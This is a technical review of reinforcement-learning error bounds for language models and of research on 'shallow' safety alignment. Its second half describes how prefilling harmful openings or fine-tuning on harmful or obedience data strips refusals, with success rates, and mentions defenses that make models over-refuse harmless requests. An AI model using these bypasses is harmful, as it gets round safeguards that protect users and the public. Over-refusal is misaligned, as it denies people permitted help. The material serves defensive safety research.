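Each pair of positions in a response contributes to the approximation error, because the earlier token shifts the prefix and the way the later token is chosen has also changed. The number of pairs grows with T², where T is the response length.

Pinsker's inequality limits ε to √(δ/2), where δ is the largest KL divergence between the next-token distributions at any prefix, so the bound becomes T(T − 1)δ. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates a bound of 1,677 for a response of 4,096 tokens with δ = 10⁻⁴, although the true change in expected reward can never exceed 1.

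### Tighter bounds

The KL divergence between the distributions over prefixes grows by at most δ per token. Applying Pinsker's inequality once, to the accumulated total, limits the prefix shift to √((t − 1)δ/2), which grows much more slowly than (t − 1)ε. This gives

error ≤ (4/3) · T^{3/2} · δ

The prefix shift also cannot exceed the shift in complete responses. If D is the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over complete responses, then

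error ≤ 2T · √(δ · D)

Li and colleagues compare the bounds at D = 0.01. The last column uses total variation distances directly, with 0.005 for the worst token and 0.05 for complete responses.

| Bound | Growth with length | From KL alone | With total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
| Classical, with the prefix shift capped at 1 | T, for long responses | 113.8 | 79.9 |
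| Accumulated KL of the prefix | T^{3/2} | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| KL or total variation of complete responses | T | 8.2 | 4.1 |

They say their method enables the first non-vacuous guarantees of improvement for long responses, but at these settings even the best bound is four times the reward range. It guarantees that an update is an improvement only if the surrogate predicts a gain of more than 4.1. For rewards between 0 and 1, g_t is at most ε, which halves every number in the table, but the best bound is then still about twice the reward range.

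With D = 0.01, the linear bound falls below 1 only if δ is under about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is impossible because D can be at most T · δ, or 0.006 at that δ. The T^{3/2} bound is slightly better, falling below 1 at δ = 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. Certifying a gain of 0.01, which would be large for one update, requires a δ a hundred times smaller. The limit on δ must also hold at every prefix the policies can reach, including those that never appear in the batch.

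In principle, a developer can always meet the condition by taking smaller steps, because the predicted gain shrinks in proportion to the step size and the error bound shrinks in proportion to the square of the step size. But smaller steps do not reduce the disagreement between the inference and training software.

### Why clipping tokens does not restore the guarantee

PPO's clipping depends only on the sampled token's probability ratio, which gives little information about the rest of the distribution. It also applies in only one direction. If a token in a poorly rated response has become much more likely, PPO leaves its gradient unclipped because the update will push the probability back down. This makes sense when training caused the increase, but not when it comes from a difference between the sampling and training software.

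Li and colleagues describe a switch of experts that changes a token's probability between 0.001 and 0.9. If the inference software gives it 0.001 and the training software 0.9, the ratio is 900, and in a response with a negative advantage the token gets 900 times its normal weight. (They state the probabilities the other way round, which would give a ratio of 1/900.)

Setting the gradient of such tokens to zero removes the spikes but does not restore the guarantee, because δ is a property of the two policies, and deleting terms from the loss does not change either policy.

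### Dropping whole responses

Li and colleagues' method, Trust Region Masking, discards a response if the KL divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. The update still divides by the original batch size, so a discarded response counts as zero in the average. The method computes each divergence over the full vocabulary, using scores that the inference and training software already produce. Storing these scores takes a lot of memory, since a 4,096-token response with a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 410 million of them.

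The objection to masking tokens also applies to discarding responses, since neither changes the policies, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The method discards nothing if the threshold holds at every reachable prefix, and if the threshold fails at any of them, the bound no longer applies, however few responses the method discards. In practice, the discard rate is a warning sign that the policies have drifted apart, and discarding extreme responses reduces gradient noise.

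Li and colleagues also prove a guarantee that does not require the threshold to hold everywhere. It subtracts the share of discarded responses and other error terms from the gain the surrogate predicts. They recommend keeping more than 70 per cent of responses, but at 70 per cent the predicted gain would have to exceed 0.3 for the guarantee to ensure any improvement.

A limit on the worst token discards a response if any of its tokens exceeds the limit, so it discards long responses more often. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the limit, about 90 per cent of 1,000-token responses are kept, compared with 37 per cent of 10,000-token responses. Li and colleagues propose variants that average over the response to reduce this bias against long responses.

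The researchers tested the method by training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with GRPO, using different software for inference and training. Training was less stable with PPO's clipping than with token ratios alone. A limit of 0.05 on the worst token kept training stable, as did a limit of 0.001 on the average token. When they doubled these limits, neither kept training stable by itself, but the two together did. They do not report how many responses the limits discarded.

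The limits are far looser than the theory requires. For a 4,096-token response, a worst-token limit of 0.05 gives an error bound of about 2,600, even if the limit holds at every prefix.

### Average drift and the worst token

The average divergence can be small even when the divergence at a rare prefix is large. Suppose the policies differ at only one prefix, where the KL divergence is 1, and the rollout policy reaches it once in 10,000 responses. Then D is 0.0001, but δ is 1. Li and colleagues use a similar example to argue that controlling the average is "provably insufficient".

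The example shows that the average does not limit δ, but it can still limit the error. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that does not involve the worst token. For rewards between 0 and 1,

error ≤ 4 · E_μ[ sum of the total variation distances at the response's tokens ]

In the example, this bound is below 0.0003, so the surrogate is very accurate despite the large δ. For 4,096 tokens and D = 0.01, the bound is at most 18, regardless of the worst token. That is too weak to certify an update, but not much worse than the 8.2 that Li and colleagues get by also assuming a tiny δ. The bound fits their finding that limiting the average was enough to stabilise training better than it fits their argument about the worst token.

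### Limiting divergence instead of ratios

Qi and colleagues also criticise PPO's clipping, but they keep a separate decision for each token. When a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, PPO clips it because the ratio is 100, even though the probability has changed by less than 0.01. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is a much larger change, 0.19, but its ratio of 0.81 is inside the usual clipping range.

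Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) blocks a token's update only if the update would move the token's ratio further from 1 and the divergence at that prefix already exceeds a limit. To save memory, DPPO can estimate the total variation distance from the change in the sampled token's probability. This estimate is never too high, but it can miss changes among the other tokens.

In a stability test, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should approach 100 per cent accuracy on them. Training collapsed with unclipped token ratios and with MiniRL, the algorithm from the December experiments, which measures changes from π_old instead of μ. DPPO, which measures changes from μ, stayed stable, but it collapsed when the researchers switched it to π_old.

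The researchers then looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilise training with unclipped token ratios. In responses with negative advantages, they blocked updates for tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, and this was enough. No more than 0.5 per cent of updates met this condition. A cutoff of 0.8 did not prevent the collapse. Because they changed only these updates, the result is strong evidence about the cause of the collapse. It also shows that a token-level rule can stabilise training, even though it cannot restore the formal guarantee.

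DPPO's advantage does not appear in every set-up. In tests of Qwen3-8B-Base on four mathematics benchmarks, *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* reports an average accuracy of 49.5 per cent for DPPO and 49.1 per cent for GRPO. CISPO, which caps large token ratios but blocks no updates, reached 54.4 per cent, although it collapsed in Qi and colleagues' stability test.

### An error bound for each response

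The bounds so far concern expected reward. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* instead bounds the difference between two gradient estimates for one stored response, one using the response ratio and the other using token ratios:

difference ≤ |A| · ( e^Λ − 1 ) · ( ‖ω₁‖ + … + ‖ω_T‖ ), with Λ = |log w₁| + … + |log w_T|

where A is the response's advantage. A program can calculate Λ from the stored probabilities, without knowing anything about prefixes outside the batch. But the bound grows exponentially with total drift. If every log-ratio is 0.001 in size, the factor e^Λ − 1 is 1.7 for 1,000 tokens and 59 for 4,096. It also ignores cancellation. If half of the 1,000 log-ratios are positive and half negative, the response ratio is exactly 1 and the two estimates nearly agree, but the factor is still 1.7.

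The paper uses this bound to argue that its random acceptance test, which gives accepted tokens a weight of 1, brings the token-level gradient closer to the correct one. The proof has a gap because it also sets these weights to 1 in the response ratio that serves as the target. If the test accepts every token, the new bound is zero, even if the true response ratio is 2.72. The method might still work for other reasons. Accuracy fell with or without the test as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16, but the runs with the test were more accurate throughout.

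### FlashREINFORCE

*FlashREINFORCE* keeps token ratios and limits the remaining error by discarding responses that have drifted too far. Its bound gives each position its own limit. If ε_t is the largest total variation distance at position t, κ is the average over positions of the largest KL divergence, and advantages are at most 1 in size,

error ≤ 2 · ( ε₁ + … + ε_T )² ≤ T² · κ

The paper uses this bound as a reason to monitor drift over whole responses, not as a guarantee for the algorithm. The algorithm divides each response's loss by its length, so it does not optimize the surrogate that the bound describes.

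For each token, the program computes the KL divergence between the old and new distributions over two outcomes, the sampled token and any other token. It averages the divergence over the response and discards the response if the average exceeds a limit. This needs only probabilities that the program already stores, but it can miss large changes. If the sampled token keeps a probability of 0.5 while the other 0.5 moves from one alternative to another, the measured divergence is zero.

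The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with and without this check, using responses about four updates old. The table shows average accuracy on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

| Updates | With check | Without check |
|---|---|---|
| 3,968 | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| 4,992 | 32.2% | 30.6% |
| About 5,900 | 33.7% | 30.6% |

The check made little difference for the first 4,000 updates. After that, accuracy without the check levelled off but did not collapse. In another experiment, a check with a limit of 0.003 discarded only 0.13 per cent of responses. In earlier runs, the researchers had instead required the geometric mean of the token ratios, the quantity GSPO clips, to stay between 0.999 and 1.001. That rule discarded up to 99 per cent of the data, and training collapsed.

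One experiment compared discarding whole responses with masking individual tokens, using a limit of 0.001 for both. Training stayed stable for 2,160 updates when responses were discarded. With token masking, accuracy on a competition benchmark fell from 51.9 to 26.3 per cent by update 1,237, and the training reward fell almost to zero.

The paper attributes this collapse to masked tokens remaining in the prefixes of later tokens. But the same limit is much stricter for one token than for an average over thousands. A token with a probability of 0.5 exceeds it when that probability changes by only about 0.02. The KL version of DPPO uses a limit of 0.05, which allows a change of about 0.16, and it never blocks updates that move a ratio back towards 1. The experiment therefore shows only that this particular token-level rule fails.

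### Do the bounds predict collapse?

The published bounds are too loose to separate stable runs from unstable ones. In the FlashREINFORCE run with the check, the measured divergence averaged about 0.0009 per token near the end. T² · κ is then at least 15,000 for a 4,096-token response, yet the run was stable and accuracy was still improving.

One reason is that the bounds assume the changes at all positions add up in the worst possible way. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token answer, only the 400th choice affects the reward, and its value does not depend on the prefix. The surrogate is therefore exact no matter how much the other tokens drift, but with δ = 10⁻⁴ the classical bound on its error is still about 100.

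A different calculation gives a much smaller bound if the token ratios stay close to 1. Let v be the largest variance of a token ratio at any prefix. The surrogate's error at position t comes from the product of w_t − 1 and the prefix's cumulative ratio minus 1. This product averages to zero after any prefix, so the products at different positions are uncorrelated and their variances add up. For rewards between 0 and 1, this gives

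error ≤ ½ · √( (1 + v)^T − 1 − T · v )

When all the ratios are near 1, v is about twice the KL divergence. At T = 4,096 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the bound is then about 0.34, compared with 8.2 for the linear bound. The new bound grows roughly in proportion to length while T · v is small, and exponentially after that. At the 0.0009 measured in the FlashREINFORCE run, it would be about 20, which is too large to certify that run either. v may also be far larger if there is even one prefix where an expert switch can produce a ratio of 900.

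The theory is more useful as a qualitative guide. In Qi and colleagues' unstable runs, the disagreement between the inference and training software grew until performance collapsed, and limiting drift from the rollout policy prevented this. But the bounds treat positive and negative advantages alike, while the harmful updates in those runs came from responses with negative advantages. The bounds also describe a single update, and the failures developed over hundreds or thousands of updates.

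Some collapses have little to do with drift. When FlashREINFORCE changed only how the loss averages over tokens, and left the ratios and the check unchanged, responses grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens in about 150 updates, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 18.8 to 45.3 per cent. None of these experiments varied response length while holding the divergence per token fixed, so they do not test whether the error grows with T², T^{3/2} or T.

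## Safety behaviour concentrated in the first tokens

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, a goal that applies to whole responses. But the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so a model can make a harmful response very unlikely by lowering just one of them. A model that never writes the first token of a harmful answer never writes the answer, even if it would readily continue from that token. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) calls this pattern shallow safety alignment.

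Changing the opening is enough because a base model (one without alignment training) already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun. The same predictability caused the over-refusal in sequence-level distillation. Qi and colleagues gave two base models 330 harmful requests, supplied the first words of each response, and had GPT-4 judge whether the result was harmful.

| Opening supplied | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
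|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The aligned versions of these models nearly always use such openings. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time, and the aligned Gemma with "I am unable" 96.7 per cent.

The weakness appears when something gets the response past its opening, so tests that only ask harmful questions do not reveal it. When the researchers started the aligned models' responses with harmful text, the share of harmful results rose from near zero to more than half.

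### Measuring divergence by position

To see where alignment had changed the models, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers written by another model and computed, at each position t,

KL( π_aligned(· | s_t) ‖ π_base(· | s_t) )

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" found that the KL divergence between aligned models and their base versions was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones, for both Llama and Gemma. The paper describes this as spending most of the KL "budget" on the first few tokens.

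The budget comparison is misleading because the KL penalty in training averages over the policy's own responses. An aligned model almost never writes these harmful answers, so changing its behaviour deep into one would add almost nothing to the penalty. The low divergence there suggests that training gave the model little reason to change, not that the penalty for changing was too large.

### What the whole-response objective asks for

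Whether the exact sequence-level objective favours shallow safety depends on how it scores a response that starts harmfully and then breaks off. Suppose a base model starts its response to a dangerous request with harmful text 70 per cent of the time, and in 5 per cent of those cases it breaks off and refuses. A harmful response scores −1, a safe one scores 0, and β = 0.1.

| Policy | Probability of a harmful start | Probability of recovering after one |
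|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Optimum if recovered responses count as safe | 0.10 | 0.999 |
| Optimum if any harmful start counts as harm | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

If responses that start harmfully and then recover count as safe, the optimal policy almost always recovers after a harmful start. If they count as harmful, every ending after a harmful start scores the same, so the optimal policy continues as the base model would. Both policies exactly optimise the whole-response objective, so the second policy's safety behaviour is shallow because of how recovered responses are scored, not because the objective is split into token terms.

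Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves a general version of the second case. If the first k tokens determine how harmful a response is, the expected-harm gradient for every later token is zero. Young's conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them, is too strong because it assumes that the opening determines the harm. If a response that recovers from a harmful opening counts as safe, the recovery step has a nonzero gradient.

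This gradient can still be too small to matter, because it is proportional to the probability of a harmful start. As long as the model in the example recovers only 5 per cent of the time, training pushes the probability of a harmful start towards about 0.0002. At that point, only one response in 5,000 can train the model to recover. Qi and colleagues give the same explanation for reinforcement learning, and add that people writing demonstrations have no natural reason to begin a refusal with harmful text.

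DPO's sequence-level comparison contributes to the concentration of safety behaviour in the first tokens. DPO trains on harmful prefixes when the rejected response is a harmful answer, but its loss depends only on the total margin, which the opening tokens alone can produce. Once this margin reaches 5, the gradient weight on every token, including those deep inside the harmful answer, falls to 1.3 per cent of its initial value.

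Young proposes adding a penalty when the model fails to start a refusal after prefixes from a separate collection of harmful text. Where the harm is already determined, the optimal solution adds a constant to the log-odds of a refusal word. A constant of 5 raises a probability of 1 per cent to 60 per cent, but raises a probability of one in a million to only about 0.015 per cent. Young also notes that refusing midway may sometimes be worse than finishing the response and adding context.

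### Do early tokens receive larger gradients?

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes shallow alignment to autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue a response in the way it began. The paper formally assumes that, after some position t_c, the base model gives each next token in the training responses a probability above 1 − ε.

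Two propositions follow from it. The first is that late next-token probabilities respond weakly to changes in the model's parameters, with a gradient smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how quickly the logits can change. The second is that the loss gradient at the start of training comes mainly from positions up to t_c, both for demonstrations and for DPO. A theorem extends this to several training steps if the steps are small and the probabilities change smoothly.

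The measured probabilities are far from what the assumption requires. Lyu and colleagues tested two Llama base models on refusals and harmful answers to 256 requests. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, √(2ε) equals 1, so the first bound gives no reduction. Lyu and colleagues say the result supports a softer version of the assumption.

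The proof of the second proposition does not establish that the opening dominates the gradient, even when ε is small, because the upper bound on the late gradient grows with the number of late tokens. For ε = 0.01 and 320 late tokens, the bound is about 46C, while a single opening token can contribute at most about 1.4C. The true late gradient may be far below this bound. The theorem also assumes that training changes the opening, and proves only that the later probabilities stay close to the base model's.

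A simpler explanation is that once a refusal has begun, the base model's next-token probabilities already match the training data, even if the model is not confident in any one token. Under the log loss, the average gradient on the logits after a prefix is the model's next-token probabilities minus the frequencies in the training data. Suppose the training refusals continue "I cannot" with "help" half the time and "assist" the other half, and the base model gives each word a probability of one half. Each example then moves the logits, but the movements cancel on average. At the first token they do not cancel, because the base model rarely starts with "I" and the training refusals usually do.

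Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, make the stronger claim that next-token training inherently gives early tokens larger gradients. They argue that the signal from later tokens weakens as it passes through longer chains of computation, and that early tokens receive extra signal because they affect every later prediction. The conference version, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, gives the same explanation.

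The claim does not follow from the loss Bach and colleagues use, which is an unweighted sum of −log π(y_t | s_t) over positions. The gradient on the logits at a position depends on the probabilities there, not on the position. If the first token has a probability of 0.99 and the fiftieth 0.01, the gradient at the fiftieth is roughly 100 times larger. In a transformer, the loss at each position also passes through the same number of layers. Losses at later positions do affect the internal computations at earlier ones, but Bach and colleagues exclude this effect by defining a position's gradient using only its own loss term.

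Qi and colleagues measured larger gradients on early tokens than on later ones when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers. An aligned model gives the openings of such answers very low probabilities, which is enough to explain the result.

Divergence by position is an imperfect test of deep safety, as Bach and colleagues' measurements show. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the divergence between the aligned and base versions fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 later. Although the later value is well above zero, the aligned model gave harmful responses in 90.1 per cent of tests that began with harmful text. This is consistent with Young's theory. All positions share the same weights, so training the opening also changes later probabilities, but not necessarily in a way that helps the model recover.

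Their remedy, which does not depend on the gradient claim, penalises the tokens that the base model favours most compared with the aligned model. In the same kind of test, it reduced harmful responses from 90.1 to 14.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 85.9 to 44.3 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with little change in general ability.

### Training models to recover

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to add the missing examples. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to write a refusal r after a request x and the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, using the loss

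−log π( r | x, h₁ … h_k )

In half the cases k was zero, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. The training data combined 256 such examples with the original model's answers to ordinary requests, so that the model's other behaviour would change little.

| Test | Harmful responses before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Response begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Response begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
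| Adversarially optimised prompts | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

On general instructions, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

This method uses the ordinary next-token log loss, so the improvement did not require a different objective. Lyu and colleagues' experiments include a control that separates the effect of the data from that of further fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on refusals alone, on refusals that followed 50 harmful tokens, and on refusals that followed harmful text inserted partway through another refusal. For the last version, they tried 32 positions and chose the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text.

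| Training data | Harmful start, 50 tokens | Harmful start, 100 tokens | Harmful text within a refusal, 50 tokens | Harmful text within a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals alone | 80.4% | 84.3% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 9.0% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from within a refusal | 11.0% | 21.2% | 3.4% | 5.9% |

The first two rows use the same refusals and the same token-level loss, so the large difference between them is strong evidence that a lack of recovery examples, rather than next-token training itself, caused most of the failures. Recovery transferred only partly to situations missing from the training data. In tests with harmful starts, Gemma-2-9B gave 29.2 per cent harmful responses at 100 tokens after training on harmful text within refusals, compared with 22.6 per cent after training on harmful starts.

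The protection from recovery training also fades as the harmful text gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested models after much longer stretches. After 500 tokens, models trained to recover refused about 40 per cent of the time, while models without such training almost never did. The test searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so it would miss a model that recovered later or continued harmlessly without refusing.

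Zhang and colleagues also found that the models' internal states still contained usable information about the harm, although the models did not act on it when generating normally. The researchers inserted the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn during generation. A simple linear classifier applied to the model's internal state at these tokens separated harmful from harmless text with over 99.5 per cent accuracy. Using the classifier to stop generation blocked nearly all harmful continuations at depths up to 2,500 tokens, with few false alarms on ordinary tasks.

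### Protecting the opening during fine-tuning

Many companies let customers fine-tune their models, which can remove refusals even when the customer's data is harmless. Qi and colleagues tried to prevent this by limiting changes to the opening tokens. Let Δ_t be the log-probability of token t under the original aligned model minus its log-probability under the model in training. Their loss for each token is

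( 2 / b_t ) · log( 1 + exp( b_t · Δ_t ) )

The gradient of the fine-tuning loss is the ordinary log-loss gradient with each token's term multiplied by 2σ(b_t · Δ_t), where Δ_t is the token's log-probability under the original model minus its log-probability under the model being trained. This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was under the original model. It shrinks faster when b_t is larger. The value of b_t is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token has become 7.4 times as likely, its weight is 0.04 if b_t = 2 and 0.90 if b_t = 0.1. The model can therefore learn new content later in the response while its opening stays close to the original.

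The table shows the share of harmful responses after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary loss | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary loss | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of unconditional obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The main drawback was Llama-2's lower accuracy on grade-school mathematics, which was 37.4 per cent with the constraint and 41.7 per cent without it. Gemma lost no accuracy. The constraint preserves the opening refusal but does not teach the model to recover after a harmful start.

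In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) select tokens by vocabulary instead of position. Their method, PACT, finds the 50 tokens whose average probability increases most from the base model to the aligned model, measured on safe responses to harmful questions. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "provide", but also the comma. During fine-tuning, a KL penalty keeps the probabilities of these tokens close to those of the original aligned model, with larger weights on tokens whose probabilities increased more.

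A harmful training example can distort this reference, because the aligned model also becomes less likely to refuse after reading harmful text. PACT therefore computes a second set of reference logits without the user's prompt and mixes it with the first. The second set gets between 27 and 73 per cent of the weight at early positions, and less at later ones.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mix of grade-school mathematics and 10 per cent harmful data. They measured accuracy on the mathematics and the share of harmful responses on HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Safe LoRA and AsFT are earlier defences that restrict how the model's weights can change.

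| Method | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Harmful | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Harmful | Gemma-2-9B accuracy | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.6% | 7.0% | 73.4% | 9.5% | 73.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.7% | 94.5% | 75.6% | 87.0% | 75.7% | 86.0% |
| Constraint on opening tokens | 56.0% | 80.0% | 77.6% | 78.5% | 78.6% | 42.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 73.7% | 44.5% | 72.9% | 9.0% | 78.7% | 57.0% |
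| AsFT | 80.5% | 48.0% | 78.1% | 95.0% | 73.6% | 87.0% |
| PACT | 80.9% | 29.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% | 79.8% | 14.5% |

PACT had the lowest harm rate on all three models, and its accuracy was no more than a point below that of ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy fell further behind on a news-classification task without harmful data, where it scored 88.6 per cent and ordinary fine-tuning scored 90.9. The constraint on opening tokens protected these models much less than it had protected Llama-2 and the older Gemma, but the two studies used different training set-ups and safety tests.

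Most of PACT's benefit seems to come from something other than choosing a few tokens. On news classification with 10 per cent harmful data, 73.0 per cent of responses were harmful with a KL penalty over the full vocabulary. Restricting the penalty to the chosen tokens reduced this rate to 69.0 per cent, weighting those tokens reduced it to 51.5, and adding a reference without the prompt reduced it to 10.5. Safety also stayed fairly stable when PACT constrained up to 1,600 tokens. Using the full-vocabulary penalty with the prompt-free reference would show more directly whether the choice of tokens matters.

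### Reasoning models and newer training

Newer models also have this weakness. Zhang and colleagues found that refusal collapsed after short harmful openings in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25 per cent of the time after 100 harmful tokens. Bach and colleagues found that Qwen-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful responses 96.1 per cent of the time after a harmful start. These are all 2025 models, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

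Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which could give them time to reconsider. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. A linear classifier used the model's internal state at the first thinking token to predict whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88 per cent. The token itself was a poor predictor, so the predictive information came mainly from how the model had processed the prompt.

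When the first 20 per cent of a model's thinking was fixed and eight endings were sampled, the endings nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Turning thinking on left the majority decision unchanged for at least 70 per cent of prompts, and none of the four models improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Existing defences mostly made the models refuse more requests of both kinds.

Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early decision is not necessarily bad, since many requests are easy to classify. The first 20 per cent of a long chain of thought can also contain hundreds of tokens, so the behaviour is less concentrated than what Qi and colleagues found. Still, the result suggests that giving a model more thinking tokens does not by itself teach it to reverse a bad start.

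Training can change where safety behaviour is concentrated in a response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before writing an explicit decision. The aligned and unaligned versions then diverge throughout the assessment, and the divergence peaks near the decision token instead of at the start of the response. The two versions converge again after the decision, so the measurement provides no evidence that the aligned model has learned to reverse a wrong decision.
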